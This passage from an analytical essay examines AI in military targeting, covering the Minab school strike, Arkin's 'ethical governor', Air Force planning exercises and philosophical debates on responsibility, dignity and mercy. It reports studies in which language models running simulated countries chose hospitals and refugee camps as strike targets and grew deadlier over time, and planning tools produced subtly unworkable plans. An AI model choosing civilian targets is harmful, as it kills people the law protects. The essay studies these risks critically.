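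The public record strongly supports the first finding. The school was on Google Maps, and Central Command had time to look before the war began. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Recklessness is harder to establish from outside, because it depends on what particular people knew. If the analyst's note never reached them, they did not know about the school, but if they bypassed warnings that their data was old, they knew at least that some of their targets might no longer be military. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

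In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is very likely right, which would mean a human was in the loop when the missiles hit the school.

### Several reviews of one old record

Minab was a pre-planned strike on a fixed site. Nobody was firing from the school, no soldier had to decide within seconds, and the building had been clearly visible to satellites for about a decade. The case is more informative about review, because the conditions for reviewing the target were about as easy as they get. It offers little guidance on how well people and software tell fighters from civilians in a street battle.

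Several people looked at the site over the years, but repeated review makes a mistake very unlikely only if the reviews are independent. Suppose each reviewer misses one error in five. Three independent reviewers will all miss fewer than one error in a hundred. But if all three consult the same outdated entry and the same old picture, they will tend to miss the same error, and the third review adds almost nothing. Running the entry through Maven did not add an independent check either if Maven was working from the same record.

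The analyst who spotted the changes in 2019 had looked at newer evidence. In this case, a second source of information was more useful than a second approval, and it need not have been secret or expensive. Some targeting experts want software to compare every proposed target with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. That would produce some false alarms, since public maps can also be out of date and an enemy could falsely list a site as a school. Fifty false alarms on a list of 1,000 targets would mean 50 new pictures or phone calls before the first strike.

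In street fighting, a second source is harder to find and there is less time to consult it. An American planner could have found the school in Minab on Google Maps, but the officer in Erbil could not have used it to learn that more than 100 people were sheltering below two snipers in al-Jadida.

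## Whether AI can make the judgement itself

People approved the strikes in al-Jadida and Minab, each of which killed more than 100 civilians, so having a person decide does not guarantee a good decision. A machine might decide better. To take over the whole decision, it would have to establish the facts, apply the legal categories to them, and weigh civilian lives against military advantage.

### Arkin's argument

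The best-known argument that machines could make this judgement is in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a 2009 book by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. His hypothesis, he told The New York Times in 2008, was that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can".

Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, who are far from perfect. He cites a 2006 American military survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and about one in ten said they had mistreated a civilian. He argues that a robot would not need to shoot first to protect itself and would not seek revenge for a dead friend. He also thinks it could avoid interpreting new information to fit existing expectations, which he sees as one cause of the Vincennes crew's attack on Iran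 Air Flight 655.

Most of these advantages apply to soldiers in danger, and an officer reviewing a target folder in an office is not in danger. The mistakes in Gaza and Minab came largely from poor data, haste and permissive rules, and a machine can work from the same data under the same rules. Arkin does not claim that such machines are ready. He has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they can meet his standard, and he expects them to work alongside soldiers on narrow missions.

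### The ethical governor

Arkin's group built a prototype of one part of his design and tested it in a simulation. They named it the "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and blocks any strike that breaks a coded constraint. Its rule is roughly:

Strike allowed = target identified with enough certainty AND no prohibition broken AND at least one order requires the attack AND expected civilian harm within the limit for that target

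The governor is stricter than the law of war because it requires an order before it fires. Without an order to attack scouts, it would not have fired at the girl with the radio.

In one simulated mission, a drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, a crowded apartment building on another and a stationary taxi nearby. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs.

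| What the governor checks | Result for the convoy | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target identified? | Yes, as an enemy convoy | Recognition software, with a certainty threshold that people set before the mission |
| Does the strike break a prohibition? | Not if the bomb misses the hospital | Coded rules and a map of protected sites |
| Does an order require the attack? | Yes, to engage enemy convoys | The rules of engagement |
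| How much civilian harm is acceptable? | "Low", because the target's importance is 2 out of 5 | A table that the designers filled in |
| Is there a suitable weapon and aimpoint? | Yes, a bomb that spares both buildings but may kill people in the taxi | A search through the options |

Arkin's group openly assumed that other software could tell fighters from civilians and report how certain it was. Those tasks are most of the problem in a city. The governor also cannot react to a fact missing from its data. If it had checked the strike on Minab against the American database, it would have found the building listed as naval and allowed the strike.

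The values in the example also came from people. Somebody gave the convoy a 2, decided that a 2 justifies "low" civilian harm, and decided how many deaths count as low. The search method contains another value judgement. The program starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the release position that would do the least harm. It moves to a less effective weapon only if even that position is unacceptable. In the group's invented figures, the bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy and a Hellfire only 20 per cent, but the bomb endangers civilians within 2,000 feet and the Hellfire only those within 20. Firing all four missiles would succeed about 59 per cent of the time, if their chances are independent, and might well spare the people in the taxi. Someone has to judge whether their lives are worth the drop from 90 to 59 per cent, but the program never compares the two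 options because the bomb is already within the limit.

Engineers could fix the search and replace the crude table with software from 2026, but they would still have to specify how the software should trade one outcome against the other.

The governor is more promising as a check on strikes that people have already approved. It can block a strike but can't start one, and it would check the no-strike list every time, even when staff are tired. But staff might stop looking for mistakes because they expect the governor to catch them, much as some of Maven's users reportedly expected warnings it did not give.

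### How well people do

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine others. Seven of the ten dead were children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the military was looking for a white Toyota Corolla that it believed was connected with another attack. Drone crews followed Ahmadi's white Corolla for about eight hours. When he and his colleagues loaded containers of water into the car, those watching mistook the containers for explosives.

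The US Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war. He blamed communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, meaning that people interpreted what they saw as support for what they already believed. Video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought the child was easy to miss.

A program that only counted people might have noticed the child, and another could have checked whether an aid group used the office where Ahmadi stopped. But a scoring program that started from the report of a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, could have made the watchers' mistake, because each stop and each container would have raised the car's score. A system could correct confirmation bias only if it assessed the evidence without assuming that the original suspicion was right.

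The drone operators who attacked civilians in the Ukrainian city of Kherson failed morally. In May 2025, the United Nations Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian forces' attacks with small drones on the city and nearby settlements along the Dnipro river had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds more since July 2024. Operators had used live video to follow people travelling on foot, by bicycle and by car, and had dropped explosives on them. They had also attacked ambulances. The commission concluded that the attacks were deliberate and amounted to war crimes and the crime against humanity of murder.

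Every one of those operators was a human in the loop who could see the victim clearly. Their cameras might have helped other operators avoid mistakes, but these operators used them to hit civilians. Anyone who compares AI only with an ideal officer, careful and humane, is leaving out cases like Kherson.

Kherson still gives less support to Arkin's proposal than it seems to. A governor with a rule against attacking civilians would have blocked these strikes if it had recognised the victims as civilians and nobody had turned it off. But the commission found that the attacks were systematic and coordinated, and a command that wants to terrorise a city won't install a governor. An autonomous drone with different instructions could have carried out the same attacks without an operator who might refuse. Machines could prevent crimes that soldiers commit against their commanders' wishes much more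 easily than crimes that the commanders want.

### Whether better prediction leaves judgement to people

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay expect AI to make people more important in war. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as how likely it is that a van contains rockets. Judgement determines what the possible outcomes are worth, such as how bad it would be to bomb a baker instead. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect good data and sound judgement to become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier, because people need both to make use of predictions.

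A simple calculation shows why both are necessary. Let *p* be the probability that the van carries rockets, *M* the cost of letting a rocket truck escape and *W* the cost of wrongly bombing a baker. Bombing the van has the lower expected cost only if:

*p* > *W* ÷ (*M* + *W*)

If wrongly bombing a baker is nine times as bad as missing a rocket truck, the commander has to be at least 90 per cent certain that the van carries rockets before striking it. If it is 99 times as bad, the commander has to be at least 99 per cent certain. A better sensor can reduce uncertainty about what the van carries, but its data can't show whether the ratio should be nine or 99. The legal rules on doubt and proportionality are more complicated than this, but an attacker still has to decide how much doubt to accept.

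Goldfarb and Lindsay think full automation works best with good data and clear aims. An army fighting in a city usually has incomplete data, and its officers disagree about how much civilian harm is acceptable.

Goldfarb and Lindsay explain why AI makes human judgement more valuable, but an army may not provide more of it. In Gaza, software produced far more proposed targets, so people had much more to judge, which fits one half of their argument. By several officers' accounts, though, some units responded by giving each target less attention.

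Language models are a harder test of their theory. A model can now produce a reasoned answer about whether six deaths would be excessive, including comparisons with other cases. It may only be predicting what a person would say, but that matters little for a particular strike if it can reliably predict what a good commander would decide. The human judgement then lies in choosing which commander the model should imitate, and one such choice could govern thousands of strikes.

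The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has tested this kind of imitation in its In the Moment programme, with medics treating casualties rather than officers choosing targets. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff. The researchers used difficult cases to measure four tendencies in each person, including how far they favoured patients from their own unit and put their own safety first. They then adjusted language models to decide in a similar way. When participants had to choose between a model matched to them and an unadjusted one, they delegated to the matched model 85 per cent of the time. Their trust ratings also rose as the match got closer, but the correlation was only a little above 0.2.

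The experiment shows that engineers can copy some human priorities and that people prefer a system whose priorities match their own, but not that those priorities are right. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so a medic who treats comrades first may be breaking the law, and a model matched to that medic would reproduce any breach. Likewise, a targeting model matched to an officer who accepts 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter would reproduce that judgement.

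Dstl (2026), the British defence laboratory, describes a similar trial in which medics reviewed another "medic's" answers and then decided whether to delegate to it. The organisers revealed only afterwards that this medic was an AI, so prejudice against machines could not have affected the choice. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, a DARPA contractor, says that the second phase of In the Moment began in April 2025 and aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation". This phase extends the work to cybersecurity, which is still far from lethal targeting.

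### The Air Force's planning contests

The US Air Force has compared people and AI in a series of exercises called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, both matched weapons and aircraft to targets that had already been identified. AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the exercise, said that some of the AI's plans would not have worked and that the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives one of his examples, a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

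The U.S. Department of War's account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, says the software is about as accurate as people. This is consistent with Claude's remarks if the human plans had about as many faults. But at a similar error rate, the much faster software produces many more bad solutions. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The account also mentions a case in which 70 per cent of recommendations were valid, and says that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones. A planning staff could not check all 6,000, though it would need only one good solution for each problem.

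Two months later, in DASH 3, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, according to *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which Henley wrote for the Air Force. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

The comparison favours the machine in some ways. It sets the best of several tools against people in general. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Participants also lacked their usual classified networks and data. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing into a form its software could use. Weather had caused one of the known errors in DASH 2,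 but the DASH 3 simulation did not fully include it, and staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield.

Still, the tools had no experience of these problems either. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people forgot parts of it under pressure, as they might in a real war. The result is good evidence that AI can be better than people at combining many stated facts into a workable plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating plans is one of 13 steps in his team's model of the process.

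Exercises in 2026 went further. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that one exercise combined tools for three of those steps, and that an officer said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken the week before. A later exercise, which Henley describes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, changed the rules of engagement while participants were working and gave them problems without a perfect answer. That is closer to real judgement, but neither account gives an error rate.

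None of the published DASH scores measures whether the target was lawful or whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. In DASH 2 the target was given in the question, so a plan to bomb the wrong house could still be viable.

### Language models in simulated wars

Drinkall's 2025 experiment measured what kinds of target AI chose. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same language model, and lasted 14 turns. In each turn, a country could take three actions from a list of 30. Half of these were strikes, including five on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

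LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one civilian target in 66.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7 per cent. These figures count all six countries over a whole simulation, which allows up to 252 actions. LLaMA-3.1, the worst of the three, averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, while random choices would have produced about 42. The models therefore chose civilian targets far less often than chance, but still too often for anyone to let them choose targets alone.

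The models also chose deadlier targets as the simulated wars went on. Drinkall used past conflicts to give each civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. Expected deaths per strike rose from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing a model on one strike at a time could miss this increase.

Drinkall had no human players for comparison, and he acknowledges that a list with so many strikes on it may have encouraged aggression. The models also chose from a menu that clearly labelled each target, so they did not have to work out whether a building was a hospital, and they attacked hospitals that were labelled as such. In a real city, a system could attack a building it had correctly identified as a hospital, and it could also misidentify one.

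Two newer benchmarks test models more directly on the law. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) asked 21 commercial and open-source models 519 questions based on American military doctrine, including the law of war and the rules of engagement. It recorded wrong answers and refusals, and found systematic failures. *WARBENCH* (2026) uses scenarios from real conflicts, each with legal annotations by two experts. It found that the models made much worse tactical decisions under conditions like those of real deployment.

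The three models in Drinkall's study were already old by late 2026, and companies have released much stronger ones even since the two benchmarks appeared. These may well make fewer legal mistakes, so researchers should rerun the tests before citing the old failures as limits of AI. The old results show that a model that usually avoids civilian targets can still sometimes choose one.

DARPA is also trying to develop tests for autonomous weapons in a programme called ASIMOV. According to DARPA (2024), the programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a system is to handle it. Seven organisations received contracts, including the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. The programme has two phases and lasts 24 months, according to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*.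 T. J. Klausutis, the programme's manager, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." *REBAR* (2026), a DARPA-funded paper, proposes a reference benchmark for the ethical readiness of autonomous systems.

Klausutis has reason to be doubtful, because a benchmark needs an answer key. If 60 of 100 experienced commanders would approve a strike and 40 would refuse it, a system that approves it agrees with the majority, but the majority may be wrong. The test can show at most that competent commanders would give the same answer as the system.

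### Facts, legal categories and values

AI can already do some kinds of fact-finding with little help, such as comparing thousands of satellite pictures or remembering every number in a briefing. It could also correct some human errors, as the child in the Kabul video suggests. But most facts that decide difficult urban cases concern a person's role or purpose, and these facts are often missing from the data. There is no public evidence that any system can establish them in a city as reliably as a careful team with time to ask questions, though there is also little evidence of how reliable such teams are.

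*Legal classification* is easier for a machine if someone has already established the facts. If you tell a language model that a man drove ammunition from a factory to a port and did nothing else, it can apply the ICRC's criteria and answer that he has not taken a direct part in hostilities. The best models of late 2026 may do this as well as a military lawyer, although the public tests do not show this. Where states and experts disagree about the law, someone has to tell the model which interpretation to follow. A model could be very useful as a second opinion, particularly if it had to list the facts that would change its answer.

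AI can produce an answer when asked to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, and it can partly imitate a particular person's priorities. It is harder to test whether the answer is right, but some failures are easy to identify. A system is unreliable if it approves a strike on two snipers that would kill six civilians in one district, but rejects one that would kill four in another, when there is no other relevant difference between the cases. It is also unreliable if its answer changes when someone rewords the question, or if it chooses a strike that kills more civilians for no extra advantage. Testers could look for all of these faults without settling what counts as "excessive" civilian harm, and they could test human officers in the same way. A system that passed would be consistent, possibly more so than many officers, but it could still consistently approve strikes that kill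 too many civilians. Some objections to letting AI decide would apply even if it did not make that error.

The most important missing evidence is a direct comparison of human and AI judgement on real urban cases. An army could take old target files from several cities where investigators later established who was present. It could give the same files, without the outcomes, to experienced teams, to AI systems, and to teams using AI. For each group, it would then count the civilians marked as fighters, the fighters missed, and the cases correctly judged to have insufficient evidence. The files would need to include shared phones, displaced families and outdated records. Al-Jadida would be a good test of whether any group checks where the evicted families went.

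Such a trial would have to be large. If people wrongly approved 5 per cent of the files and a machine 3 per cent, each would have to judge about 1,500 files for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Armies rarely investigate strikes well enough to supply that many reliable outcomes, and the strikes they do investigate are not typical. A trial on old files also can't test how an enemy would respond to the machine. If fighters learned that it never attacked vehicles with a red cross on the roof, some would paint red crosses on their own, and the machine's error rate from the trial would no longer apply.

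## Why a person should decide even if the machine is more accurate

Suppose an army runs that trial and the machine is more accurate. Of every 1,000 proposed strikes that the army ought to refuse, experienced officers approve 50 and the machine approves 30. Letting the machine decide would prevent 20 more wrongful strikes, so anyone who still wants a person to decide has to explain what justifies allowing those strikes.

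*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA in 2022, argues that states must use autonomous weapons once these obey the law of war as well as the average system with a human in the loop, because the weapons spare soldiers danger, psychological harm and moral risk. By contrast, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked in a 2013 report whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if it saved lives on average. If it is, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify it.

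### Someone has to answer for the dead

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew that they wanted to surrender, and may have calculated that guarding them would cost too much. Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, asks who should stand trial, and argues roughly as follows:

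1. A just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. The programmers can't, if they warned the army of the risk or if the machine has learned behaviour they could not predict.
3. The commander can't, because the machine chose the target and its orders did not determine that choice.
4. The machine can't, because answering for a crime means being open to punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
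5. So it is wrong to use such a machine in war.

The result is a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing. Sparrow thinks that leaving such a gap treats the enemy like vermin. He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

He compares these machines with child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them but are too young to bear the blame themselves. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight in Uganda and neighbouring countries. Simpson and Müller argue that Kony and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out, because they gave weapons to people who weren't competent to use them. They think an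 army that deploys an incompetent machine is responsible for the same reason.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military law also holds commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Heyns doubted that commanders would understand a weapon's programming well enough for this doctrine to apply. But a commander is also directly responsible for the decision to launch, as with artillery shells that may land off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He sees a gap in responsibility only when a machine chooses in some fuller sense, partly for ends of its own. A drone sent to attack rocket trucks has the ends that people gave it, so by Sparrow's reasoning its commander can be held responsible for it.

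Simpson and Müller do leave a smaller gap in responsibility. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame. Similarly, if an army used robots that wrongly attacked one civilian for every 100 fighters, nobody would be to blame as long as the robots put civilians at less risk than human troops do and that risk was as low as the technology allows. The army might still owe compensation, as a drug company might for a rare side effect.

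Deaths like these already happen in wars fought by people. The American inspector general found no violation of the law of war in the 2021 Kabul strike, although all ten people killed were civilians. Criminal law also leaves a wide gap. Marta Bo, a legal researcher, explains in Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, though a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires.

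Armies could narrow the responsibility gap without putting a person in the loop. Heyns suggested naming the responsible people in advance, recording every lethal use and reviewing all the footage. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", by which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility beforehand for whatever the machines do. A general who had to sign one would have a strong reason to ask about error rates. But signing would not make the general guilty of what they could not foresee, and an army might simply find a willing scapegoat.

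Sparrow's argument therefore still supports the conclusion that an army should not use an autonomous weapon if no one with real control over its use will be accountable for it, but the argument does not show that a person must approve each attack.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Responsibility for a strike may be unclear even when an officer approved it using a decision-support system. Sparrow described a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and asked whether the pilot is still to blame if the display is wrong. Small Wars Journal calls the usual answer "accountability by default", in which the last operator bears the whole burden but may have had neither the time nor the information to contest the recommendation.

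*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people in other fields take the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water. It had too little, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters for weeks.

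In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Once the angle became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

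Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, plaintiffs and the press blamed the manufacturer and its software. The technicians could not see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident becomes news immediately and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it. She studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and a few striking cases can't show how often courts or armies wrongly blame operators.

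Target review fits her description closely. A bombed school is news within hours, the software is secret, and an officer's name is on the approval. The officer who had thirty-six seconds to review each building would be an obvious person to blame, even though someone else decided how many buildings to list and how many officers to assign. According to the officer known as B., the army had told reviewers that Lavender's output was good enough. Punishing a reviewer would not change the army's decision to accept that output.

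Bo applies similar reasoning to Minab, arguing that if planners configured the targeting platform to use old data, that was itself a breach of the duty to take precautions. This moves responsibility back to people who had time to think. Schieman worries that responsibility could spread further, so that many of us share the blame for wrongful killings by machines acting on our behalf. In most targeting, several people each control part of the result. An army can record what each of them decided, but it can't fairly treat the final approval as covering all of those decisions.

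So the responsibility argument doesn't justify an army adding an approving officer who can't really check anything. Adding one makes responsibility look settled but places it on the wrong person.

### Whether a machine's decision is an affront to dignity

Heyns and the philosopher Peter Asaro would still object if a named general answered for every shot and the machine killed only enemy fighters. Their argument runs:

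1. Taking a life is justified only if someone who can grasp what that life is worth has decided to take it.
2. A machine can't grasp what a life is worth.
3. So a machine that decides to kill someone wrongs that person, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed him with the same missile.

Heyns wrote that a human being somewhere has to make the decision and take moral responsibility for each life lost. He pointed out that people let machines make line calls in sport but not decide court cases, and that legal systems are reluctant to try defendants in their absence. Facing a machine, he wrote, the target has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy" (quoted in Renic and Schwarz 2023, *Crimes of Dispassion*). Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that the legal rules on distinction and proportionality implicitly require human judgement.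 Human Rights Watch makes the same case against autonomous weapons today, arguing that machines are not living beings and cannot respect the value of a life.

One objection is that armies have long killed people without considering them as individuals. A gunner who shells a crossroads knows nothing about the people there. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, call the moral line between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones illusory. Sharkey (2018), who is looking for the best arguments against autonomous weapons, agrees that other weapons also compromise dignity and advises critics not to rely on dignity alone. Heyns counted the lack of a human decision among the reasons for banning mines, but that doesn't answer the objection for artillery, which no one proposes to ban.

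Renic and Schwarz answer that the wrong lies in how the target was selected, not in what the explosion does to a body. When a stray shell kills the bakery driver, nobody has classified him. When software uses his journeys and phone calls to classify him as a fighter and a weapon attacks him, he dies because of a process that could not understand the innocent explanation. The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that pick out individual people, and has little force against one that shoots down incoming missiles. The campaign group Article 36, which published *War criminality* (2022), draws a similar line and wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, as opposed to military vehicles.

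An objection that is harder for Heyns to answer concerns the people at risk. If the families above the garage could choose between an officer who approves 50 wrongful strikes in 1,000 and a machine that approves 30, most would surely choose the machine. Simpson and Müller compare the machine to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers are still better off if it makes them less likely to drown overall.

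Simpson and Müller's comparison depends on more than accuracy, because they hold that a policy must be justifiable to each person it puts at risk. Suppose 20 million people face a danger that will kill about 40 of them. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another reduces expected deaths to 11 by making one million people five times as likely to die as before. They consider the second policy objectionable even though fewer people would die.

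Targeting software could easily work like the second policy. In a hypothetical city of one million civilians, human targeting mistakes kill 50 people, spread evenly across the population. A machine's mistakes kill only 30, but 20 of them belong to a group of 10,000 people who share phones and often change address. The machine raises that group's risk from one in 20,000 to one in 500. Although it is more accurate overall, these people have a good reason to reject it. They have the same reason to object if the machine only recommends strikes and officers approve them all.

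The dignity argument applies in a more limited way to a system that only recommends targets. An officer who studies the driver's file and asks what he was doing at the garage gives him the consideration that Heyns demands. If the officer checks only that the voice on the phone is male, the driver does not get that consideration and gains nothing from having a human press the button.

### Acting for the right reasons

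Picture a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country goes to war against them for a just cause, so he enlists, and he attacks only lawful targets. Many people feel that something is still wrong with his killings. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use this case, and that of a sociopath who obeys the rules although moral reasons mean nothing to him, to build an objection to autonomous weapons:

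1. A killing in war is fully justified only if whoever decides on it acts for the reasons that make it right.
2. A machine can't act for moral reasons, because nothing counts as a reason for it.
3. So there is always something wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, even if it chooses the right target.

Purves and colleagues think deploying autonomous weapons would resemble adopting a policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths to fight. They argue that this is different from failing to screen out a few, as armies do when they recruit some sociopaths by accident.

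*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this argument and Sparrow's. It says they rest on an incoherent picture of the weapons, and that the weapons are not wrong in principle. Renic and Schwarz report that the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller likewise says such weapons "do not 'decide' at all" and only carry out targeting rules that people gave them. On that view, the reasons that matter are the commander's. Renic and Schwarz call Heller's claim true but incomplete, because engineers train these systems and do not simply program them. Heller's reply is convincing for a drone told to destroy rocket trucks, since the commander's reason for attacking one covers them all. It is less convincing for a drone told to attack fighters in civilian clothes, because whether a particular man is a lawful target depends on facts the commander never considered.

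The second premise is disputable. A language model can already list the considerations for and against a strike and change its answer when those considerations change. No targeting test could settle whether it acts for reasons in doing so, because that is a question about minds.

The objection also has less practical force than it first seems. Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations can outweigh it, such as machines making significantly fewer mistakes. They discuss a clever landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Their objection applies to this mine, because it chooses whom to kill without the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which makes no choice. They concede that the clever mine would still be a moral improvement in sparing civilians. It would be hard to justify using an ordinary mine to the parents of a child it killed by saying that the clever one had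 a moral defect the ordinary one lacked.

The argument may therefore favour a person over an autonomous weapon when the two are equally accurate, but it can't justify 20 extra wrongful strikes. It is more useful as an objection to careless approval. An officer may approve a strike because the score is above the cut-off and his superiors are demanding targets, but neither fact could justify killing the man in the file. Something the man does in the war could justify it, but the officer can act for that reason only if he knows what it is.

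### Mercy and refusal

Scharre's sniper team let the girl with the radio go, although he believes that shooting her would have been legal. Soldiers have also refused orders that were plainly criminal. The argument from such cases is:

1. People sometimes spare someone they may lawfully kill, and sometimes disobey an order to kill unlawfully.
2. A machine does neither unless someone has planned for it in advance.
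3. Both kinds of restraint prevent harm that rules and orders would allow.
4. So people should keep the decision.

Heyns feared that machines built to meet the legal minimum would never exceed it. He wrote that human soldiers are capable of depravity, but also of "some measure of grace and compassion".

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that soldiers are often cruel and may seldom show mercy. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites the American survey of troops in Iraq that Arkin used, in which soldiers said they had seen war crimes and not reported them. It argues that a machine need only behave better than the average soldier. The Russian drone operators in Kherson saw people clearly on their screens and could have spared them, but killed them. Rebera and Wood (2025) cite the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine as evidence that soldiers' virtues still matter in remote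 warfare. If they do, an army that keeps people in the decision also has to choose and train them well.

Comparing accuracy would not settle this dispute, because mercy can be counted as a mistake. In a trial that counted missed fighters, letting the girl go would lower the sniper team's score. A machine could score better partly by killing lawful targets whom decent people would have spared.

Using fewer people also makes it less likely that someone will refuse to take part in an unlawful campaign, and one person's refusal can expose or obstruct what a whole command is doing. The American targeting cell of 2003 had roughly 2,000 people, and a cell of roughly 20 using Maven reportedly matched it. Suppose one soldier in 100 would refuse or report an unlawful campaign, and that each decides independently. At least one person in the larger cell would almost certainly do so, compared with a chance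 of about 18 per cent in the smaller one. The one-in-100 figure is invented, and real soldiers influence one another, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect. A tyrant with fully autonomous weapons would need still fewer willing people.

Software can therefore weaken this protection even if a person approves every strike, because a smaller staff leaves fewer people who might refuse and fewer witnesses. Much of what outsiders know about how the Israeli army used Lavender comes from officers who later talked to reporters.

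Keeping people in the decision also places a burden on them. Blog of the APA gives as one reason for autonomous weapons that they would spare soldiers the psychological burden of killing. Heyns wanted people to feel that burden because he thought it restrained war. He recalled that leaders who made the central military decisions of the world wars went on to found the United Nations. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, doubts that machines would lift the burden completely, because people working alongside them would remain morally entangled in what the machines do.

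The argument for having a person decide still holds against autonomous weapons used on people, mostly because a person can refuse to attack. Mercy depends more on the circumstances. A reviewer who sees only a score and an address has little reason to show mercy, while a soldier who sees a child herding goats may decide not to shoot.

### Killing as a routine

Anger causes some atrocities, and a machine that feels none would not commit those. Renic and Schwarz reply that people have carried out some of the worst killing in history calmly, as a matter of procedure. They claim that highly systematic killing erodes restraint by turning the targets into entries in a category and by leaving the people who kill them with fewer decisions to make. They say explicitly that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide.

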